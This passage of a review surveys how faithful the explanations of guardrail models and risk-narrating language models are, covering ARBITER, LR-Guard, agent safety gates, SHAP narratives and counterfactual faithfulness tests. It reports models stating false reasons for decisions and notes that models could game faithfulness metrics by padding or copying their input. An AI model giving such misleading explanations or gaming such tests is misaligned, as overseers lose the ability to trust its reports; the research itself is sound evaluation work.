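The confidence also differs from the probability of harm because it covers only the leading category. If the model gives a request probabilities of 0.32 for malicious code, 0.30 for hacker attacks, 0.28 for access control and 0.10 for safe content, the probability of some kind of harm is 0.90, but the confidence is only 0.32. The published rule would let this request through at the threshold of 0.5 that the researchers used for requests. An operator who wanted a risk estimate could add up the probabilities of all the harmful categories.

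The 8-billion-parameter model had the highest average F1 of the guardrail models compared, 82.8 across ten sets of requests. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the model flags), here on a scale of 0 to 100. It depends only on the model's verdicts, so a high F1 is not evidence that the model's confidence is calibrated or that its explanations are faithful.

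### Citing the words that made a request unsafe

A guardrail model can also write out its reasoning before its verdict. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this and called the result ARBITER. ARBITER writes the best case for a harmless reading of the request, the best case for a harmful reading, and a comparison of the two. It then states which case is stronger and gives its verdict. If the verdict is "unsafe", it also quotes the words or phrases that make the request unsafe. The base model wrote the reasoning for the training examples, with at most 24 tokens for each case and 40 for the comparison, so each part is about a sentence long.

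Ordinary fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens, which gives long parts more influence than short ones. Take an output with 88 tokens of reasoning, 5 of cited phrases, 15 of formatting, one for the winner and one for the verdict. If every token has the same loss, the verdict accounts for less than 1% of the total and the reasoning for 80%. Islam and colleagues instead average the loss within each part and then add up the parts with fixed weights:

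$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{verdict}} + 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrases}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{winner}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reasoning}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{format}}$$

The alignment term moves the model's internal representation of the deliberation closer to its representation of the correct reading and, for unsafe requests, of the cited phrases. If this term is excluded, the verdict in the example now accounts for 37% of the loss and the reasoning for 4%. The exact weights had little effect on F1, which stayed between 87.0 and 88.7 when the researchers varied one weight at a time between 0.05 and 1 and kept the others at 1.

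With the ordinary loss, reasoning made the verdicts worse. On ToxicChat, a set of real user requests, the two-sided reasoning lowered F1 from 81.3 to 70.8. With the new loss and the same reasoning, F1 was 82.2. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with the new loss and no reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the loss.

ARBITER's written deliberation did not always support its verdict either. Two annotators read 200 outputs and found that the deliberation agreed with the final verdict in about 85% of them. In the rest, a reviewer who relied on the deliberation would have been misled about the verdict itself, not only its causes.

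Islam and colleagues tested the faithfulness of the cited phrases by deleting them. They took harmful requests that ARBITER had correctly flagged, removed the first cited phrase, the first two, the first three or all of them, and ran the model again. The probability of "unsafe" started at about 0.99 and fell by 0.44 to 0.81 when they deleted all the phrases, depending on the training and test data. The average fall across the four deletion settings and all nine combinations of data was 0.53.

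So the verdict does depend on the cited phrases, but the test doesn't show whether it depends on them more than on other words. Deleting "pipe bomb" from a question about building one leaves a harmless question, and any competent classifier would lower its estimate. The researchers don't report what happens when an equal number of uncited words are deleted, a comparison needed to show that ARBITER cites the words that most affect its estimate. They also left out false alarms, such as the student's question about the test, where a reviewer most needs to know what triggered the alarm.

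ARBITER's results show that matching the annotators and being faithful do not always go together. ARBITER learned which phrases to cite from annotated examples, and the researchers scored its phrases against such annotations. The table compares three versions of the model, trained on different datasets, on the WildGuardMix test requests.

| Training data | Match with annotated phrases (F1) | Probability of "unsafe" after deleting all cited phrases |
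|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 72.4 | 0.39 |
| WildGuardMix | 78.1 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 62.7 | 0.43 |

The version whose cited phrases best matched the annotations depended least on those phrases for its verdict. When every cited phrase was removed, it still rated the remaining text, on average, as more likely unsafe than safe. It may have learned to detect other signs of a harmful request that the annotators did not mark. The comparison is rough because each version was tested only on the requests it had flagged correctly.

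Most guardrail models are far worse at matching annotated evidence than at giving the right verdict. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 5,000 examples, each containing a request, a model's reasoning and its final answer. Three large language models labelled each part by majority vote and quoted the passages that justified the label, and people stepped in where no quotation could be found in the text. The larger version of YuFeng-XGuard was the best at citing evidence. Its verdicts had an F1 of 88 for requests, 86 for final answers and 84 for reasoning, but the words it cited had an F1 of only 12, 14 and 15.

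These scores are low enough to worry a reviewer who relies on the model to find the harmful passage. However, they don't measure faithfulness, and scoring by overlap penalises brevity. If the annotators mark a passage of 20 words and the model cites only the three most important words, its precision is perfect, but its recall is 15% and its F1 is 26%.

### Reconstructing reasoning that was never written

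ARBITER is slow because it reasons in words. It took 9.8 seconds per request when it handled requests one at a time. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a faster successor, LR-Guard, which took 0.5 seconds. LR-Guard adds 32 trainable placeholders to the request: eight for the harmless reading, eight for the harmful one and 16 for the deliberation. The model computes internal states for all of them in a single pass, then writes its verdict and the cited phrases.

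A reviewer who wants to see the reasoning can switch on a second set of trained weights, which turns the stored states into text and brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. The researchers trained these weights to reproduce what ARBITER, the teacher, had written about the same request. LR-Guard produces the text after the verdict, and the text does not affect it, so at best the text describes how LR-Guard reached the verdict.

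Islam and colleagues compared the reconstructed text with ARBITER's. They turned both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. The averages ranged from 0.83 to 0.89. One annotator also read 100 examples and found that all three parts of the reconstruction kept the teacher's meaning in most of them.

The similarity scores show that LR-Guard can write much the same text as its teacher, ARBITER, which is useful to someone who wants ARBITER's style of explanation at a lower cost. But they don't measure whether the text reflects how LR-Guard reached its decision. The two models disagree on some requests, since LR-Guard had a higher F1 than ARBITER in six of nine settings. When their verdicts differ, a faithful explanation of LR-Guard's decision should differ from ARBITER's, so high similarity would count against faithfulness.

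The score is hard to interpret even as a measure of what the placeholders contain. The weights that generate the text have access to the whole request as well as the placeholders, and might produce a similar text from the request alone. Two texts about the same request also share most of their vocabulary, so they can be similar overall even when their conclusions are opposite. Knowing the score for a text generated without the placeholders would help.

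Islam and colleagues tested whether the placeholders affect the verdict by replacing their states with states from another request of similar length. States from a request with the same correct label raised the model's confidence in that label on average, while states from a request with the opposite label generally lowered it. This is good evidence that the placeholders influence the decision, and since they were trained to support the reconstruction, there is some reason to expect that the text draws on them too. However, the test did not reconstruct the text after a swap. If the verdict moved towards "unsafe" and the text stayed the same, the text would not be describing what changed the verdict.

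### Checking a reason against the policy

A reviewer may also want to check that the reason applies the right rule, since rules vary between companies and change over time. YuFeng-XGuard's larger version accepts new rules in its prompt, but when instructions widened or narrowed its existing categories, only 65% of the items it flagged broke the revised rules.

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, split the question in two. Let C be the written policy, X the text under review, R the rationale and Y the verdict. One automated judge scores whether R applies C correctly to X, and another scores whether Y follows from R. The overall score is a weighted average:

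$$S = \lambda\,J_{\text{policy}}(C, X, R) + (1 - \lambda)\,J_{\text{verdict}}(R, Y)$$

The split separates errors that need different fixes. A rationale can misread the policy and still lead logically to its verdict. It can also identify a real danger but be followed by the verdict "safe", which Wang and colleagues call under-enforcement. In over-enforcement, the rationale supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe". Wang and colleagues found both kinds of error in a model fine-tuned on unfiltered rationales, and fewer when they kept only high-scoring rationales for training.

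ConsisGuard adds a training term that acts on the model's internal states. The researchers find the components most involved in writing rationales and in giving verdicts, and the term pushes their average activity towards the pattern found in high-scoring examples. This reduced both kinds of error further. Accuracy improved only a little. The average F1 on five sets of requests was 81.6, compared with 80.8 for GuardReasoner, an earlier guardrail model that reasons before giving its verdict.

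A rationale with a high score is easier to audit, but it can apply the policy correctly and support the verdict without being faithful to how the model reached that verdict. Suppose someone asks for a poison to kill a neighbour, and the model reacts only to the word "poison". It can still write that the request breaks the rule against violence because it states an intent to kill. The reviewer would discover the problem only when the model blocked a question about rat poison. The training encourages such rationales because the teacher model is given the correct verdict before it writes the example rationales. In their work on ARBITER, Islam and colleagues criticise this practice for producing arguments for a predetermined decision.

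### When an agent reads the explanation

Some guardrail models send their explanations back to an AI agent, which can then revise its plan. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which one model predicts the consequences of an action before another model, the agent, carries it out. In the strictest version, a gate blocks any action whose predicted risk is too high, and the agent receives an explanation and suggestions for a safer alternative. The researchers examined "decision faithfulness", meaning whether the agent's decisions are based on the content of the prediction. This is separate from whether the explanation names what influenced the predictor's risk estimate.

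The researchers altered the feedback in office-style digital tasks. In one condition, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as "This workspace contains several folders and documents," and removed the numerical score, the policy information and the suggested actions, but kept the risk judgement that controlled the gate. In another, they reversed the risk judgement and the advice. In a third, they replaced the prediction with the result of trying the action in an isolated copy of the environment. The table gives the results for an agent based on Qwen3.5-27B, with both measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

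| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions and no gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of a trial run | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Unrelated text gave a higher safety score than the real explanation, and reversed feedback gave the highest. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps its permissions or leaks information, so an agent that gets little done has few chances to lose points. GLM-5.3-Flash showed the same pattern with unrelated text. With Gemini-3.7-Flash, both safety and completion fell, so the normal feedback seemed to help that agent with safety.

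Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents do not faithfully use the content of predictions. The figures for Qwen support the narrower claim that most of the safety gain did not need an informative explanation, since the gate still worked without one. But task completion fell by 10.5 points without the useful text, which suggests that the agent had been using it to find permitted ways to finish. It is unclear how much of the drop came from losing the explanation, because the policy information and suggestions were removed with it.

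A predictor can correctly identify a hazard but score the risk too low to block the action. In one recorded case, an agent in a simulated household had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the agent received feedback to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation did not allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor's text still mentioned the live strip but described the hazard as manageable, and the risk score was 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The gate allowed the action, which failed the safety check.

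A rise in a safety score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is good. A fairer test would keep the gate and the risk judgements fixed, change only the explanation, and count completed tasks as well as violations. Even an explanation that passed this test might not be faithful. Suppose a guardrail model blocks a report because it contains the word "publish", but its output advises removing the personal details. The agent removes them and also drops the word "publish" while rewording the report, so the new version passes. The advice was sensible and the outcome was good, but the model will still block a later report that contains "publish" and no personal details, and the same advice won't help the agent fix it.

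## Using a second model to put a risk estimate into words

The models described so far explained their own risk estimates. A hospital or a bank can instead compute the risk with one system, often an ordinary statistical model, and have a language model describe the result. The language model must then state the size of the risk and the reasons for it without having worked out either, and it can get both wrong.

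### Words for the size of a risk

Suppose the old woman's family asks what a 0.12 risk of death within 30 days means in plain words. The official scales for such words conflict. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. The European Commission has a different scale for the side effects of medicines, and the European Medicines Agency uses the Commission's terms in its template for drug information. IPCC terms overlap, so the table gives the narrowest one that fits.

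| Risk | IPCC scale | European side-effect scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Exceptionally unlikely | Uncommon |
| 0.05 | Very unlikely | Common |
| 0.12 | Unlikely | Very common |
| 0.50 | About as likely as not | Very common |
| 0.80 | Likely | Very common |

Each scale makes sense for its own purpose. An event with a 12% probability will probably not happen, but a side effect that affects 12% of patients is common by the standards of side effects. A family that reads "unlikely" in one letter and "very common" in another can't tell that both mean 12%.

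The same word can also change meaning within one organisation. In the IPCC's *Communication of uncertainty in the Working Group II Fourth Assessment*, "unlikely" meant a probability of 10 to 33%. The IPCC's later guidance widened the range to 0 to 33%, so a 5% risk can now be "unlikely" as well as "very unlikely".

Putting a risk estimate into words loses information even when the words follow an agreed scale. "Unlikely" covers both 0.12 and 0.30, so a ward that calls in a specialist for risks above 0.20 couldn't tell from the word whether to call one. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer a numerical range without the terms where the evidence allows it. They also warn that readers may interpret the words differently when the consequences are severe.

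### How well language models choose the word

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested whether nine language models could choose suitable words for the output of another model. They simulated that other model, which returned 100 probabilities for each case instead of one, as some systems do to show how certain they are. The probabilities came from a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve between 0 and 1:

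$$p \sim \text{Beta}\big(m(k-2)+1,\; (1-m)(k-2)+1\big)$$

Here m is the most probable value, and k acts like the number of past cases behind the estimate. With m = 0.15, the standard deviation of the probabilities is about 0.05 if k is 50 and 0.01 if k is 950. Pairing ten values of m, from 0.05 to 0.95, with ten values of k, from 50 to 950, gave 100 combinations.

The prompt listed the 100 probabilities and placed them in one of six contexts: floods, cancer, a severe drug reaction, gambling, restaurant recommendations or hikes to see the northern lights. The language model had to choose one of the IPCC's seven terms for the likelihood, and one of seven terms from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain" for the uncertainty. The researchers ran every prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are.

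The consistency score is the share of pairs among the ten runs in which the model chose the same term both times. If it chose "unlikely" nine times and "very unlikely" once, 36 of the 45 pairs match and the score is 0.8.

The calibration score measures whether stronger words go with higher numbers. It uses every pair of cases for which the model chose different words. A pair earns 1 point if the case with the stronger word has the higher m, half a point if the values are equal, and nothing otherwise. J is the sum of these points, J_max is the number of pairs, and w is the number of different words the model used:

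$$C = \frac{J}{J_{\max}} \times \frac{\log w}{\log 7}$$

The score for uncertainty uses k in place of m. The second factor severely penalises a narrow vocabulary. A model that uses two words in perfect order scores 0.36, which is lower than the score of about 0.5 for a model that picks among all seven words at random.

| Model | Likelihood: calibration | Likelihood: consistency | Uncertainty: calibration | Uncertainty: consistency |
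|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

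DeepSeek-R1-7B nearly always gave the same likelihood term for the same case, but its terms had little relation to the numbers. GPT-5.4, the only large commercial model in the test, used one word for each value of m and chose stronger words as m rose.

Because the score depends only on order, a model could call a risk of 0.15 "about as likely as not" and still do well. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues therefore also compared the chosen terms with the midpoints of published ranges. GPT-5.4 was off by 0.08 on average. This is close to the best possible result, because each word covers a range, and even perfect use of the IPCC ranges would give an average error of about 0.06 on these ten values. Seven other models had average errors between 0.24 and 0.41 and tended to overstate the risk. Overstating it by 0.24 would turn the woman's 0.12 into a word for 0.36.

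The low uncertainty scores are weaker evidence of poor performance than they appear. Most models kept to moderate terms such as "somewhat certain", which the formula penalizes. But the standard deviation of the simulated probabilities never exceeded about 0.07, so "completely uncertain" was arguably never the right description.

The value of k is also an imperfect measure of spread. The probabilities for m = 0.05 and k = 150 lie slightly closer together than those for m = 0.45 and k = 550, so a model would lose points for correctly judging the first set more certain. When the researchers scored the terms against the variance instead, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.33 to 0.54.

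Most models used different words in different settings, but neither high stakes nor the number of people affected had a consistent effect. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues put m and k directly in the prompt to test whether the models were summarising the 100 numbers poorly. Calibration then varied less between settings but didn't improve for any model, and got slightly worse for several small ones.

This makes sense if the task has two steps, summarising the list and choosing a word for the summary. Stating a value of 0.15 makes the word "cancer" less likely to bias a model's reading of the list. But the model still has no rule for whether 0.15 is "unlikely" or "very unlikely", so there is no reason to expect a model that chose the wrong word before to choose better now. The value of k is even harder to put into words, since no convention determines whether a sample size of 450 warrants "highly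 certain". The researchers also identify the choice of words as the bottleneck.

Choosing the word for a number doesn't need a language model. A program can look up 0.12 on the hospital's chosen scale and insert "unlikely (12 in 100)", and the language model can write the rest. Stating the scale in the prompt might also work, but the experiment gave the models the list of words without the ranges.

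### How measured influences become a narrative

To give reasons for a risk estimate, the language model needs a record of what raised or lowered it. For risk models that work from tables, the most common record is a set of SHAP values, one for each fact about the case. A SHAP value is the change in the estimate when that fact is added to the risk model's input, averaged over all the orders in which the facts could be added.

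Suppose the average estimate for all patients is 0.04. It would be 0.06 for a patient known only to be 81, 0.09 for one known only to be going to a nursing home, and 0.12 for one with both facts. If age comes first, it adds 0.02 and the nursing home adds 0.06. If the nursing home comes first, it adds 0.05 and age adds 0.03. The SHAP values are the averages, 0.025 for age and 0.055 for the nursing home, and together with the starting point they add up to the estimate:

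$$0.04 + 0.025 + 0.055 = 0.12$$

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, measured how accurately five language models turn such values into prose. They trained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on each of four public datasets to predict bad loans, staff departures, failing school students and failed bar exams. From each dataset, they took 100 people whose estimated risk was high enough for an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan.

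For each person, the language model received the risk estimate, the decision threshold, the three facts with the largest SHAP values, and the person's other details, shown next to the averages for people with a favourable decision. It then wrote an explanation of up to 250 words. A different language model, which did not see the correct answers, extracted every claim about a fact's value, its rank, and its direction (whether it raised or lowered the risk). The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The table gives the percentage of correct claims.

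| Model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| Mistral Large | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |

Four of the models stated the predicted probability correctly in every narrative. The small models made many more mistakes with directions, even though the prompt contained those too. If errors were independent, a model with 71% accuracy on directions would get all three right in only 36% of narratives, compared with 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

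In 86% of the cases where a narrative got the direction of a fact's effect wrong, it presented a fact that had lowered the risk as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the staff data, for example, one to five years of work experience always lowered the estimated risk of leaving. GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment.

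A language model that replaces surprising reasons with expected ones defeats much of the purpose of measuring the reasons. The most useful reason is often a surprising one, such as the nursing home in the woman's case, because it can reveal a fault in the model that made the estimate or a fact that needs a second look. The resulting text sounds right but leaves out that information.

Other errors arose because the narrative had to justify a decision. In the school data, the researchers set the threshold for remedial classes at a risk of only 0.1. For a third of the students above it, all three main facts had lowered the risk. An honest explanation would have been that the risk was modest but the threshold was low. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B instead presented strengths as weaknesses, telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

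Such errors can affect some groups more than others even when the language model ignores group membership. More women than men in the staff data had one to five years of experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important fact right in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Young employees had the same problem, and changing their stated age group hardly changed the accuracy.

A narrative can also add a cause that the risk model never used. The school prompts stated that the risk model had not used the students' health, but GPT-4o mini still mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for students in poor health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health affected the outcome.

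### Checking the text and the measurements

A program can check the narrative against a table, which is an advantage over a self-explanation. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts the rank, direction and value of each fact from a draft. The system compares these with the SHAP table and sends back a list of each fact that doesn't match and the kind of error. The model that wrote the draft then revises it. Developers can also use attributions as a target when they train a model to explain itself.

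The check has to cover whether the narrative gets each factor's direction right, as well as whether it mentions the factor. *NEURON* (2026), a clinical system that turns SHAP values into narratives, reports that its narratives covered 94% of the total SHAP influence and scored 0.81 on human-aligned criteria, compared with 0.56 for the SHAP output alone. High coverage means that the main factors appear in the text, but a narrative can mention a factor and still get its direction wrong, as GPT-4o mini did.

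Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, found such a reversal in a credit system built to prevent it. They used phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and gave it the risk estimate, the applicant's details, the four main factors with their directions, and short lists of the factors that matter most to the risk model in general. They also told it to avoid jargon and numerals, and turned off random sampling. In one audited case, the text said that three of the four factors raised the risk, when the measurements showed that they lowered it. A single case with an old model doesn't provide an error rate, but it shows that a tightly written prompt is not enough to prevent reversals.

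Pratama and Tseng partly blame the measurements. Applicants' income moved the risk estimate in its more common direction in only 53% of cases, which they treat as a sign of instability. But a high income should lower the risk and a low one should raise it, so a sound model would be expected to show a mix of directions. This mix does make a general rule such as "income lowers risk" a poor guide to any one applicant.

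Their comparison of SHAP with LIME, the main alternative attribution method, is more worrying. LIME makes small changes to a case and fits a simple formula to the resulting estimates. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important factors, but their rankings correlated at only 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few factors, a correlation of that size could be due to chance. A bank that told an applicant "the main reason was your income" might have named a different reason if it had used the other method. Checking the text against the SHAP table would not detect this problem, because the table itself may be unreliable.

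### Concepts from inside a language model

SHAP works best when the input is a short list of facts. If the risk estimate itself comes from a language model reading long documents, the influence of each word is a poor explanation. *Sparse Reasoning Chains* (2025) instead takes its reasons from the model's internal states. It explains financial risk assessments based on earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors.

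As *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) explains, a concept such as optimism usually corresponds to a combination of many of the numbers in such a state. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to separate such combinations. It turns the state x into a long list of features h, and rebuilds the state from that list as x′. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), which applies the method to finance, gives the two parts of the training loss, here with a weight λ:

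$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction. The second pushes most features towards zero, so that only a few are active at once. Researchers can then label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it. For example, they might label a feature "litigation" if it activates mainly on passages about lawsuits.

*Sparse Reasoning Chains* describes a system that extracts concepts from the model's internal states and has a language model combine them with evidence from the call into a narrative. The paper reports that these narratives were more faithful than self-explanations and more coherent than interpretations of the model's internals that weren't rewritten this way. This is plausible, since the concepts come from the model that made the assessment. But an explanation can be more faithful than a self-explanation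 and still give the wrong reasons.

A concept may be active in the model without affecting its estimate. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) examined 24 features that responded more strongly to sentences about risk than to other sentences. At the point where the model read the relevant fact, these features were about 60 times as active as on neutral text in short documents, and about 30 times as active in long ones. At the point where the model made its decision, the features looked the same whether or not the document contained the fact, even when the fact had changed the model's behaviour. A narrative based on the first point could therefore report a risk that the model had read about but ignored, and one based on the second could omit a risk that had affected the decision. The autoencoders captured only 65 to 78% of the variance in the model's states, so the fact's influence may have been in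 the part they missed.

A feature's label may also be wrong. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that sparse training can favour simple, stable signals over more varied ones. Features chosen because they are more active during reasoning may therefore respond to surface cues that accompany it. By the same logic, a feature labelled "litigation" might respond to the word "court", even in a call about a shopping centre's food court. The writing model could then turn that label into a fluent sentence about legal risk.

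Researchers can test whether a concept influences the risk estimate by steering, which means raising or lowering the concept's activity inside the model. If lowering "litigation" leaves the estimate unchanged, there is little basis for citing the lawsuit as a reason, even if the concept was highly active.

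## Testing whether an explanation tracks the estimate

Steering requires access to a model's internal states. A hospital that uses a model over the internet usually lacks that access, but it can change the model's input. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a counterfactual test in which the tester inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the output changes, the word influenced it, and the new explanation should mention the word.

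In one of their examples, a model had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The first sentence described a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and the second was "A tall person in a suit." The model answered that the first left the second open, because not all men are tall. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the second sentence, the model switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person." This fails the test because it leaves out "blue", the word that changed the answer.

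The two runs should differ only in the inserted word. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warn that a chat model needs a new session for the second run, because the earlier conversation can affect its answer. Siegel and colleagues turned off random sampling. If a hospital's model can't run without sampling, staff should first run the unedited note several times to learn how much the estimate varies by chance.

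### From changed decisions to changed probabilities

The original test treats influence as all or nothing. Siegel and colleagues object that it counts a word that moves a probability from 49% to 51%, because the most likely answer changes, but ignores a word that moves it from 1% to 49%. They therefore measure a word's impact, I, as the total shift in the model's probabilities:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \left|P_{\text{after}}(y) - P_{\text{before}}(y)\right|$$

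The sum covers every answer y. There are only two outcomes here, death and survival, so when one probability rises, the other falls by the same amount, and the impact is the absolute change in the risk estimate.

Let D be 1 if the insertion changes the decision, meaning the model's most likely answer, and 0 otherwise. Let the mention, M, be 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word, and 0 otherwise. The original test (CT) then gives the share of decision-changing insertions that the explanations mention:

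$$\text{CT} = \frac{\sum_i M_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Atanasova and colleagues report failures instead. Their main figure is the share of all test inputs for which they found an insertion that changed the model's decision but was not mentioned in its explanation.

The Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) correlates mention with impact over many insertions, with bars marking averages:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})(I_i - \bar{I})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}}$$

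The score is positive if the mentioned words had more impact on average than the unmentioned ones, and negative if they had less.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, proposed a simpler version, the phi-CCT, which replaces the graded impact with the changed decision:

$$\phi\text{-CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})(D_i - \bar{D})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i - \bar{M})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (D_i - \bar{D})^2}}$$

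The phi-CCT doesn't use probabilities, so it also works with commercial models that return only text. In a study of 75 models, it accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT scores across models, tasks and prompts. The researchers recommend it as a replacement for the CCT because large shifts in probability that left the decision unchanged were rare in their data.

### Six insertions in one note

Suppose a tester makes six copies of the old woman's discharge note and inserts one word into each. The model estimates her risk at 0.12 from the unedited note.

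| Inserted word | New estimate | Impact | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| bedbound | 0.42 | 0.30 | Yes |
| permanently (before "to nursing home") | 0.34 | 0.22 | No |
| widowed | 0.14 | 0.02 | No |
| anxious | 0.13 | 0.01 | Yes |
| recurrent (before "pneumonia") | 0.17 | 0.05 | No |
| local (before "nursing home") | 0.12 | 0.00 | No |

The average impact is 0.10. The two mentioned words have impacts 0.20 above and 0.09 below that average, which makes the numerator 0.11. The two square roots are 1.155 for mention and 0.285 for impact, so

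$$\text{CCT} = \frac{0.11}{1.155 \times 0.285} \approx 0.33$$

The CCT would have been 0.97 if the explanations had mentioned only "bedbound" and "permanently" of the inserted words. It could not have reached 1, because a word is either mentioned or not, while its impact can take any size. Six insertions are also far too few for a real test, since the score would have risen to 0.77 if the model had just left out "anxious". Siegel and colleagues used 20,000 insertions for each dataset in their 2025 paper.

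The phi-CCT is undefined here. Even the highest new estimate, 0.42, is below 0.5, so survival is always the more likely outcome and no decision changes. D is therefore 0 in every row, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The original test examines only changed decisions, so it would count zero failures, even though the word "permanently" almost tripled the woman's estimated risk and the explanation didn't mention it.

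Most estimates of rare outcomes are this low, and nearly all of CLSGen's appear to have been. The two correlations matched closely on tasks where a model chooses among answers, which is no reason to expect them to match for low risks.

A tester can partly fix this by using the threshold that matters to the user. If the ward calls in a specialist when the estimate is above 0.20, "bedbound" and "permanently" both change the decision. The explanations mention one of them, so the score is 0.5 on the original test and 0.25 on the phi-CCT. These scores depend on the threshold, so the tester should set it before seeing the results.

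The CCT doesn't need a threshold, and when a model states its risk estimate as a number, the tester can compute a word's impact from the stated numbers alone. But if the model only writes coarse values, such as 0.10 or 0.15, a word that slightly influences the model can have a measured impact of zero.

Absolute differences also understate changes in very small risks. A rise from 0.01 to 0.05 has the same impact, 0.04, as a rise from 0.50 to 0.54. Siegel and colleagues chose the measure partly because shifts between tiny probabilities rarely affect which answer a model picks. But for a guardrail model that blocks actions above a risk of 0.01, such shifts matter most. A tester of such a model could measure impact by the change in log odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), which is 1.65 for the first rise and 0.16 for the second.

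### Repeating the whole input

A model can get a perfect score on the original test without showing which words mattered, by giving a copy of its entire input as the explanation. Any inserted word then appears in the explanation, so M and the CT are both always 1.

Copying doesn't work on the correlations. If every explanation mentions the inserted word, M never varies, and neither the CCT nor the phi-CCT has a value. In the 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues turn this into a general criterion. They ask what score a model can reach if mention and impact are statistically independent, so that a mention carries no information about impact. On the original test, the answer is 1. For the CCT, independence means that the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

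$$\text{Cov}(M, I) = E[MI] - E[M]\,E[I] = 0$$

The covariance is the numerator of the correlation, up to a constant, so the expected score with plenty of data is 0. The same proof covers the phi-CCT, with D in place of I.

Models that write long explanations can benefit from this weakness in the original test. Siegel and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, a Meta model, on the sentence-pair task and on multiple-choice questions about common sense. When an insertion changed the answer, the explanation failed to mention it 29% of the time for sentence pairs and 24% for the questions, so the explanations for the questions looked slightly better. But the CCT was 0.41 for sentence pairs and only 0.08 for the questions. On the multiple-choice task, the model's explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, and they mentioned words with little impact almost as often as words with a large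 impact.

Madsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in a different test. They asked models to black out the important words in a text, then checked whether the models could still classify it. A model that blacked out everything would pass, though they didn't see this happen.

A model could still game the correlations in subtler ways. The tests insert only adjectives and adverbs, so the 2025 paper warns that a model trained to raise its CCT might learn to fill its explanations with such words. The length of explanations also affects both correlations, so the paper proposes another measure, F-AUROC, that compares explanations of several lengths.

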